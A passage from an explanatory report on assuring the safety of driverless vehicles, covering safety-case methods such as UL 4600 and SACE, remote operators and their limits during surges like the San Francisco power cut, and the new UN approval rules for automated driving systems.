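| The car knows where the crossings are | A survey of the map, and tests of whether the car recognises crossings missing from it |
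| It detects anyone on or beside a crossing from at least 40 metres away | Rates of missed and falsely detected people, by distance, light and rain |
| It treats a person who might cross as one who will | Replays of recorded encounters, including people who hesitate |
| It then stops before the crossing | Track tests on wet and dry roads |

The 40 metres is roughly the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h. The car covers about 7 metres in the half second it needs to react and another 32 metres while braking gently at 3 m/s², which a wet road allows. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a voting draft of the main American standard required claims about perception to include at least the two error rates in the second row.

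The first defeater is that a child standing behind a parked van is invisible from 40 metres, however good the detector is. The measured error rates may not include such misses, because the people who labelled the test pictures could only mark pedestrians they could see. Adding more pictures of the same kind would not fix this.

A speed rule could reduce the risk to a child stepping out from behind an obstruction. If the child might appear 10 metres ahead, the car must be able to stop within 10 metres. On a wet road, with a half-second delay before braking hard at 4 m/s², it can do so from about 25 km/h. The developer would add a sub-claim that the car slows to that speed whenever something blocks its view of the kerb. Track tests with a dummy behind a van could support this sub-claim, as could driving logs showing that the car slows at crossings where its view is blocked. The claim that the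 car yields to pedestrians would also have to change, because braking hard for a child is not yielding in the usual sense.

The second defeater concerns the road tests. Suppose the car met pedestrians at 20,000 crossings and never failed to yield, but a safety driver braked first on twelve occasions. If those twelve count as successes, the rule of three puts the car's failure rate below about one in 6,700 with 95% confidence, which supports the claim. If all twelve count as failures, the rate is about one in 1,700 and the claim is false.

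To rebut this, engineers would have to replay the twelve encounters in a simulator without the driver's braking and show that the car would have yielded in all twelve. Even one failure in 20,000 encounters would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 4,200, which is not good enough. The engineers would also need a reason to trust the simulator in the cases that worried the driver.

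Even with both defeaters answered, the claim that the car rarely fails to yield is weaker evidence about injuries than it appears. When a car fails to yield, the pedestrian usually waits or steps back. An argument that infers "rarely hits anyone" directly from "rarely fails to yield" therefore relies on the pedestrian as a human backstop, though pedestrians are untrained and never agreed to that role. The safety case needs a separate claim about pedestrians who keep walking.

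### What UL 4600 asks for

The main standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, first published in April 2020. The current third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Gatik, an American company that runs delivery trucks, bases its safety case on the standard. UL 4600 is voluntary, but UN rules on automated driving require a safety case of some kind.

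UL 4600 lists what a developer's safety argument has to address, including risk assessment, machine learning, software tools, maintenance, the supply chain and the company's safety culture. It does not set a driving test or a maximum crash rate. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, a principal contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Each clause has *prompts*, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sorts into mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended items, plus pitfalls to avoid. The prompts are meant to keep developers from forgetting things such as mud on a sensor. They cannot be complete, and the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

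The same scope statement assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision and that no one is expected to intervene. UL 4600 does not cover how well a driver stays vigilant or takes back control, so a developer cannot use it to argue that an attentive driver makes up for weak automation. It does cover people in other roles, such as maintenance.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that under UL 4600, "safe" means an acceptable level of risk as defined in the developer's own safety case. Two companies could conform with quite different targets, so a regulator who wants a particular level of safety has to set it separately. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, propose using UL 4600 together with ISO 5083, a newer international document that covers design, testing and risk criteria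 in more detail.

### Indicators that can prove the case wrong

UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why and respond. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses such as lowering speeds, restricting where the vehicles go and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

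*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators count signs of trouble before anyone is hurt. Under the standard, developers cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. For the car at the crossing, a leading indicator could be how often it brakes hard for a pedestrian, since a car that detects people from 40 metres away rarely needs to brake hard.

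Suppose the safety case allows hard braking once in 10,000 encounters and the fleet has 2,000 encounters a day. At that rate, the fleet would brake hard about six times in 30 days. The developer sets the threshold at twelve, which a fleet braking at the allowed rate would reach by chance in about 2% of 30-day periods. If an update tripled the rate, the fleet would reach the threshold within 30 days about 95% of the time. Injuries at crossings would be far too rare to reveal the change that quickly.

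However, the indicator misses any pedestrian the car misses. The car does not brake for someone it never detects, so the figure might even improve if the detector began missing more people. Ratiu and colleagues point out more generally that a violated indicator falsifies its claim, but an indicator within its limits does not show that the claim is true. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If someone is injured and no lower-level indicator had given a warning, the set of indicators was inadequate. This test is sound, but it reveals a gap only after someone has been injured. The developer could also have a second system check recordings from the cars for missed people, or put cameras at a few crossings.

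The standard also calls for each measurement to be tied to the version of the vehicle that produced it, and for developers to reconsider the indicators with every software update. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) found that only seven of the driving standards they reviewed, including UL 4600, covered how to update an approved system without repeating the whole certification.

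### SACE and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600 specifies what a safety case should cover but not how to build the argument. The University of York's SACE method supplies a procedure and reusable templates for building it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, from defining where the system will operate, through hazards, requirements and design, to verification. York has a separate method, AMLAS, for machine-learned components.

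SACE splits the top claim into one that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and another that it remains safe outside it. A planned handover to a human operator counts as operation outside the context, so the developer must justify any claim that the driver will take over. SACE still allows a system in which a person monitors and intervenes, provided the developer documents who is responsible for what.

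SACE also treats decisions as a source of hazards. A conventional analysis starts from a malfunction, whereas SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision that would be unsafe there. In one example, a car and a pedestrian are approaching an unsignalled crossing. Driving on at 50 km/h is the right decision if the kerb is visible and empty, but a hazardous one if a parked van blocks the view of it. An engineer who analyses decisions together with the surroundings has a decent chance of identifying this hazard.

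Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone else has already defined "sufficiently safe", and they cover only the work done before the system enters service. UL 4600's indicators can cover the period after that.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two early developers of safety cases, are more concerned with whether the reasoning holds. Under their approach, *Assurance 2.0*, the sub-claims of each step should logically imply the claim above them, and the developer should justify this separately. In the crossing example, the claim that the car yields follows from the four original sub-claims only if every pedestrian is visible from 40 metres. Anyone writing the justification would notice that condition. Developers also have to look for defeaters and keep them in the case, along with the response to each. They may stop when they can say that no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the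 decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A common measure compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

*strength of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]*

Suppose a safe car has a 99% chance of passing a set of simulated crossings. If the developers tuned the car on very similar scenes, an unsafe car might still have a 90% chance of passing. An assessor who was 50% confident that the car was safe should then be only about 52% confident after it passes. If outsiders devised the scenes and an unsafe car had only a 10% chance of passing, a pass would justify about 91% confidence.

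These probabilities are judgements, and multiplying them through a whole safety case would make the result look more precise than it is. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could produce implausible results. The comparison is more useful for deciding which test to run next.

### The Overarching Properties, and a trial

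In aviation, a working group that included NASA and the FAA tried to reduce the many objectives of existing standards to three *Overarching Properties*. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. *Correctness* means that the system behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. An applicant argues that the system has all three properties, using whatever evidence suits the system, if the authority agrees.

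Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried this on a small machine-learning system of their own. It identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's shared computers by measuring how their voltage changes with current, and decides how to handle them. In the trial it identified coloured LED lamps. The version for emergency lighting needed design assurance level A, partly because treating another device as a lamp could start a fire. The crew never sees the system at work, so it has no human backstop.

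The first network correctly identified every lamp in the training and validation data. It also classified every motor and every empty socket as some kind of lamp, mostly with close to 100% confidence. A second network, which flags inputs unlike those it has learned, caught these errors but missed an unfamiliar type of green lamp whose electrical behaviour resembled a blue one's.

By arguing for the three properties, the researchers found defeaters that they could not answer. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete or that they had thought of everything someone might plug in. They also had no measure of how much test data was enough, and were unsure whether they had covered every source of unintended behaviour. These doubts remained after an exhaustive analysis of a lamp, which has a few well-understood electrical properties, and far more can vary at a street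 crossing.

They also checked the system against EASA's learning assurance objectives. Thirteen remained uncovered, some because the lower assurance level did not require them or because they concerned formal plans outside the project. The researchers set aside all the human factors and explainability objectives as inapplicable, since no crew member interacts with the system. They found EASA's 2024 guidance better suited to tools that support a pilot. The Overarching Properties were easier to apply to their system but gave the authority more to judge, because it would first have to approve a custom plan.

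The trial shows that developers can use a safety argument to find out what they don't know. But Luettig and colleagues built the system, wrote the argument and assessed it themselves, so it is unclear whether an independent authority would have reached the same conclusions.

### The Nimrod, and the case against safety cases

People can also use a safety case to avoid finding out whether a system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have caught the danger, which had been in the design for decades.

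He found that the people involved had generally treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with 27 versions of a program undermined the hope that they would fail independently, drew on the Nimrod in a 2011 critique of safety cases. Her main concern is *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to find it. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis ordinarily does.

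The bias may be worse for a driverless car than for the Nimrod. By the time a company finishes its safety case, it has usually spent years and a lot of money on the vehicle, and its engineers have watched it drive well thousands of times.

Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but its value depends on what the assessor does. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's outside adviser, had failed in that role. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may even work for the developer, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021. This assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. Checking the substance is difficult too, and *ACCESS* (2024) describes the evaluation of the underlying documents as often informal, manual and error-prone.

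*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes safety cases for advanced AI models, says one benefit of an explicit argument is that third parties can spot its shortcomings. But UL 4600 does not require a developer to show its safety case to anyone outside the company.

Explicit defeaters address Leveson's objection more directly, because they make the search for faults part of the job. The lamp trial suggests this can work. But the academics who ran it had no product to release, and a developer under pressure could fill the case with weak defeaters that are easy to answer. It would be safer to give the search to people whose success depends on finding strong ones.

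Indicators depend least on anyone's attitude, since a fleet that keeps braking hard at crossings will exceed the threshold whatever its engineers believe. The engineers still choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, so they should decide both before the vehicles enter service. Indicators also work only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Ratiu and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their own argument that a response may come too late.

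### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Other industries have used safety cases the longest. Britain required offshore operators to produce them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Serious oil and gas leaks became less common over the following decades, but Britain had also created a new offshore safety regulator and changed many other rules, and the disaster gave operators their own reasons to improve. Airliners reached their very low accident rates mostly without explicit safety cases.

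In 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed the claimed benefits of safety cases for NASA, using more than 50 written sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They sorted the benefits into seven groups and gave evidence and counter-evidence for each. Such reviews can show that engineers find safety cases useful for organising their work and exposing gaps, which is plausible. Showing that safety cases reduce accidents would require comparing similar systems developed with and without them.

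Evidence from driverless cars does not yet show how much a safety case itself improves safety. Waymo organises its evidence around a safety case and has far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but it also has years of driving experience, uses expensive sensors and operates in carefully mapped cities. Its crash record cannot separate the effect of the safety case from the effects of these other factors.

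## Remote operators and the return of human dependence

When a Waymo taxi encounters a situation it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote worker. Other companies that operate driverless cars and pilotless aircraft employ similar staff. Removing the driver or pilot from the vehicle can therefore move the human backstop to an office, where it may be even easier to overlook in a safety argument.

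### Driving, assisting and supervising

Remote staff do three kinds of work, and a late response has different consequences in each:

| Work | What the person does | If the response is late |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a radio link | The vehicle may hit something within a second |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle drives itself | The vehicle waits or pulls over, which is safe only in a suitable place |
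| Remote supervision | Oversees several aircraft and changes the plan when one needs it | The aircraft continues with its old plan, which may no longer be safe |

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise. The company requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

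Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an employee can take over a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The low limit makes sense because of the delay on the link, called *latency*. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Waymo says it does no remote driving, though its letter mentions a tool for prompting a stopped car to move out of a fast lane at 2 mph, which Waymo had used only in training.

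### How often the cars ask for help

The most detailed figures on remote assistance date from November 2023, a month after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, often before it was clear that they needed help. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that cars received assistance 2–4% of the time. These figures imply that each assistant was busy with sessions 30–80% of the time. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024.

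All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo replied that its rate of requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. These percentages show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether there are fewer of them.

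Waymo (2026) did disclose its staffing, which was about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. (The fleet has since grown. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports a recall of nearly 3,900 Waymo vehicles in June.) The cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent on duty. If the cars had asked for help as often as Cruise's did, each agent would have received a request every 42 to 53 seconds on average. An agent who answers within seconds could keep up with that, so Waymo's smaller staff does not prove that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

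### Who answers, and how well

Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other six companies employ remote staff only in the United States and generally require an American licence. Markey's office considers Waymo's practice a serious risk. Waymo replies that it trains the overseas agents in local road rules, tests every agent on each type of request they may handle, and has a team in the United States deal with collisions and other complex events. It also had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025.

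Testing agents on the actual task is more informative than a driving test, which would show that an agent knows American road rules but not that the agent can judge a scene from a few seconds of video. Waymo says it measures its agents' correctness and speed, but its letter gives no error rate.

In his investigation, Markey also treats distance as a danger because it adds latency. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. That difference would matter in remote driving, but it matters less in remote assistance, where the agent takes seconds to read and think, and waiting for a free agent may take much longer.

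The companies maintain that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, and a car can refuse to follow a suggested path through a cyclist it has detected. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret the scene has little basis for rejecting the answer. Whether it behaves safely can then depend on the remote worker's judgement, even though the software does all the steering. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be assessed together.

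### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

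*Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026) gives California's regulator the company's timeline. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

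Waymo's cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met California's definition of needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since each car stopped about twice on average. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

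The remaining failures still left at least three Waymo cars obstructing emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, their director told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge. The outage had therefore delayed both the agents who could tell a car to move and the hotline staff firefighters would call if it didn't.

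Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars behaved as Waymo had designed them to, but the design made them depend on prompt answers to their requests. Waymo has changed both the software and its operations. Davidson and colleagues report that Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an alert. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers.

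Adding remote agents may not be enough if they handle each car separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent could give a car permission to go while the car in front was still waiting for an answer.

### What happens when requests arrive together

A calculation shows why a remote operation can run smoothly for months and then fail in minutes. Suppose a fleet makes 600 requests an hour, each takes an agent 30 seconds, and eight agents are on duty. The agents are then busy 62.5% of the time. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of about 1.7 seconds, and five out of six cars do not wait at all.

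Now suppose that a single event causes the same 600 requests within a shorter time. The eight agents can answer 16 a minute. If *N* requests arrive steadily over *T* minutes, and the agents together answer *m* a minute, the last car waits about

*N ÷ m − T*

minutes, and the average wait is half that. The formula applies when requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them.

| Time in which the 600 requests arrive | Average wait | Wait for the last car |
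|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, at random | 1.7 seconds | Usually a few seconds at most |
| 30 minutes | About 4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | About 16 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

The number of requests, the staff and the time per answer are the same in every row. To keep the last car's wait to one minute in the bottom row, the company would need 50 agents instead of eight. Most of them would be idle on a normal day, so a company that staffs for average demand will not have them.

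A real surge may be milder than this because some cars resolve their problems without help while they wait, or worse because a stopped car blocks others, which then request help too. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. This should help if demand builds up slowly, but not for cars already waiting at a junction.

### When an aircraft loses its link

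Radio signals to a distant aircraft often travel through a satellite in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up. The signals take about half a second to carry a picture to the pilot and a command back, and processing adds more. This delay is tolerable for changing course in cruise but not for correcting for a gust just above the runway. The US Air Force therefore had crews near the airfield handle its Predator drones' takeoffs and landings by direct radio, while crews in the United States flew the drones in between.

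The link can also fail completely. Its average reliability is a poor guide to the danger, because a link that works 99.9% of the time may drop out for 3.6 seconds in every hour or for one hour in every thousand. The aircraft needs a plan for long outages. Typically it flies a programmed route, perhaps circling for a while before it returns to land, and its transponder sends controllers the code for a lost link. Controllers also have to know the route to keep other traffic away from it.

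A lost-link plan can fail if the fault that called for it has also disabled something the plan needs. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B was flying over Arizona when its pilot's console locked up. He switched to a second console without matching its controls to those of the first, and the position of one lever shut off the engine's fuel. He saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why, so he turned off the ground transmitter, which was supposed to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles, but the accident also shows that a lost-link plan needs testing in combination with other failures.

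### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers on robot control, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate the limit with a measure called *fan-out*:

*fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time*

*Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with it. If an aircraft can fly for ten minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, the *fan-out*, or the number of aircraft one person can handle, is eleven. A person with eleven such aircraft would have no spare time, and the calculation assumes that the aircraft need attention one after another.

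Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) measured a more realistic limit by having 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves but needed new targets as the situation changed. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. The researchers suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. That limit would reduce the eleven aircraft in the fan-out example to seven.

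A navy can accept losing a missile, so this experiment provides little evidence of how many passenger aircraft one person could safely supervise. The number also depends heavily on the automation. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one and then two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. An autopilot improved their performance on all of these tasks, whereas spoken alerts helped with fewer.

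Both experiments used simulators, and the number of aircraft one supervisor can safely oversee in normal flight may be too high when several need help at once. Suppose a storm closes an airport and seven aircraft need new destinations. If the supervisor spends three minutes on each, the last one waits 18 minutes for its turn. A driverless taxi could wait at the kerb, but an aircraft would be using fuel or battery charge it may need to reach the next airport.

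### Safe without an answer, or a barrier that counts

Developers can design a vehicle to stay safe even if a remote operator never answers. Testers can check this by cutting the link at random moments and then by withholding answers from the whole fleet at once. They need the second test because dozens of taxis waiting at junctions where the traffic lights are out can block an ambulance, while a single one is mostly a nuisance.

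If the vehicle fails such a test, the safety case has to treat the remote person as a safety barrier. It has to specify a maximum response time and an acceptable rate of wrong answers, unannounced trials to measure both, training for the specific task, and enough staff for the largest surge in requests that one event could plausibly cause. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate remote operations.

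Judging remote staff by their performance on ordinary days would overstate how much safety they add, because a surge in demand weakens their protection much as a shared cause of failure weakens a monitor. Suppose that outside surges, staff respond correctly and in time to 99% of dangerous situations, but a tenth of all dangerous situations arise during surges, when nobody responds in time. The staff would then miss about 11% of dangerous situations overall, compared with 1% outside surges.

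Waymo's changes after the power cut include information about outages, which should let more cars proceed without an answer from remote staff, and extra staff, who make a prompt answer more likely. Both rely on a working link to the cars. If a power cut also took down the mobile network, each car would have only the information and instructions already on board.

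## Approving driverless road vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments write common vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules for approving automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no driver. The manufacturer has to show that the system can do the whole driving task by itself. The drafters postponed rules on remote assistance. During a power cut, San Francisco's firefighters learned how much Waymo's cars depended on prompt answers from remote staff. An approval authority would want to learn about that dependence from the manufacturer's application.

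### Two legal instruments

The forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members accept vehicles in different ways. A *UN Regulation* falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval, while a *Global Technical Regulation* (GTR) falls under a separate 1998 agreement that also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. The drafters aimed to give both the same technical requirements.

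| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Legal effect | Authorities grant approvals, which other parties that apply the regulation accept | None until a country writes it into its own law |
| Start | End of January 2027, unless too many parties object | In the UN's global registry since 24 June 2026 |

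UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for the UN Regulation is slower. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The notice still prints the number 185 in square brackets, but later drafting papers treat it as settled.

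Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The session report recording these votes is reproduced in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle rule-making. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American agency NHTSA, explains that once the forum has established a GTR, each party should start its own procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and must tell the forum in writing if it finds that it cannot. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations.

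Many older UN regulations were written for vehicles with drivers, so the forum also amended nearly ninety of them to cover automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, urban shuttles and delivery robots may still need their own vehicle category.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Most of the performance requirements are qualitative. Under the January 2026 draft that Sidley analysed, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever matters for the driving task, and try to lessen the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Unlike the lane-keeping regulation, this draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer may choose how to apply that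 benchmark if it explains its choice.

The rules treat failures differently depending on whether a feature needs a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, explains that such a feature must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's new name for what earlier rules call a minimal risk condition. The new name is more accurate because stopping in a motorway lane reduces the danger without removing it. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposed guidance clarifying that the standard is no lower for features without a fallback user. With or without one, a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules as it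 does so.

The manufacturer has to supply:

- a *safety management system*, meaning the company's organisation and procedures for handling safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with periodic internal and external audits;
- results from simulation, track tests and road tests, with reasons to believe the simulator;
- a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD;
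- a process for monitoring vehicles in service, investigating safety-relevant events and reporting them to the authorities;
- a recorder in each vehicle that stores data on what the automated system was doing.

The audit of the safety management system assesses the company rather than the car. Under the proposed guidance, the authority or a technical service checks that the company has a safety policy, names people responsible for safety decisions, manages their qualifications and has training plans. One proposed edit replaces a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. An auditor can quickly confirm that a channel exists, but needs much longer to find out whether an engineer would use it to report bad news and whether anyone would act on it. Having a safety case and an outside adviser did not prevent the 2006 Nimrod crash.

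The authority can check the manufacturer's claims with *confirmatory tests*. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises draft guidance under which an assessor may choose scenarios by studying the safety case. The tests may take place in a simulator and may cover conditions inside the vehicle's ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. SAE proposed that the manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision the system has during testing. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

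The guidance is less demanding about sample sizes. For tests of the fallback response, a European Commission revision removed references to statistical methods and now encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose. That number matters because, by the rule of three, a vehicle that stops safely in all of 30 independent tests could still fail in up to 10% of similar situations.

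A British proposal would require the automated system to have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police officers, but would also let the manufacturer rely on remote intervention or on the officer driving the car away. These options bring a person back into the system, which is practical because the task is very hard to specify in software. During a power cut, however, they work only if the remote staff answer or the officer has time to get into the car.

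### Relying on an argument more than on tests

In March 2026 Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

This approach makes sense partly because the same rules have to cover motorway lorries and city-centre taxis, and a test that suits the lorry is of little use for assessing the taxi. Developers can also tune a system to any fixed set of tests, and a two-week track programme would be far too short to demonstrate a low death rate. A safety case can combine test results with evidence about the design, and monitoring can reveal faults that appear only after millions of miles. The car industry welcomes the flexibility too, because it leaves manufacturers free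 to choose their technology.

The objection to these rules is that they have moved trust from the driver to the manufacturer and its assessor. The manufacturer writes the safety case, picks most of the evidence and holds nearly all the data. In type approval, it usually also pays the technical service that assesses the vehicle. An authority with few specialists may be able to check that the safety case is complete but not whether it is right.

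Under mutual recognition, one authority's approval can open many markets, so a weak assessment can affect many countries. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Britain's representative replied that it applied only to those that grant them. A country could therefore admit a driverless car without having anyone able to assess it.

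A company is in some ways easier to check than a driver, because an authority can audit it, demand its records, order tests and withdraw an approval. But these powers work only if the authority receives accurate information. After the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, which later fined it $1.5 million. The UN rules require the recorder's data to be retrievable in a standard format, which should make such an omission easier to detect if someone asks for the data.

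AAMVA (2026), the association of officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supports the safety-case approach. If the United States adopts this approach, AAMVA asked that NHTSA add independent review of every safety case, public summaries and periodic updates. It also suggested considering repeated audits of the management system instead of a single review at the start. These additions would partly answer the objection, because public summaries would let outsiders look for defeaters and independent reviewers would have less reason than the manufacturer to accept weak answers.

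The rules also have more ordinary gaps. A British paper from September 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements in the UN Regulation with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that matched no requirement. Another paper considers new requirements for what the system must do when expected remote support does not arrive. Japan has raised the issue of *end-to-end* systems, in which one learned model does everything from perception to planning. Engineers may be unable to find out why such a model made a particular mistake, which would weaken the root-cause analysis that approval and monitoring both depend on.

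A separate guidance document will explain the regulation's requirements without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so authorities could receive their first applications under the regulation while the guidance is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the regulation itself, with final proposals by January 2029.

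### The European Union

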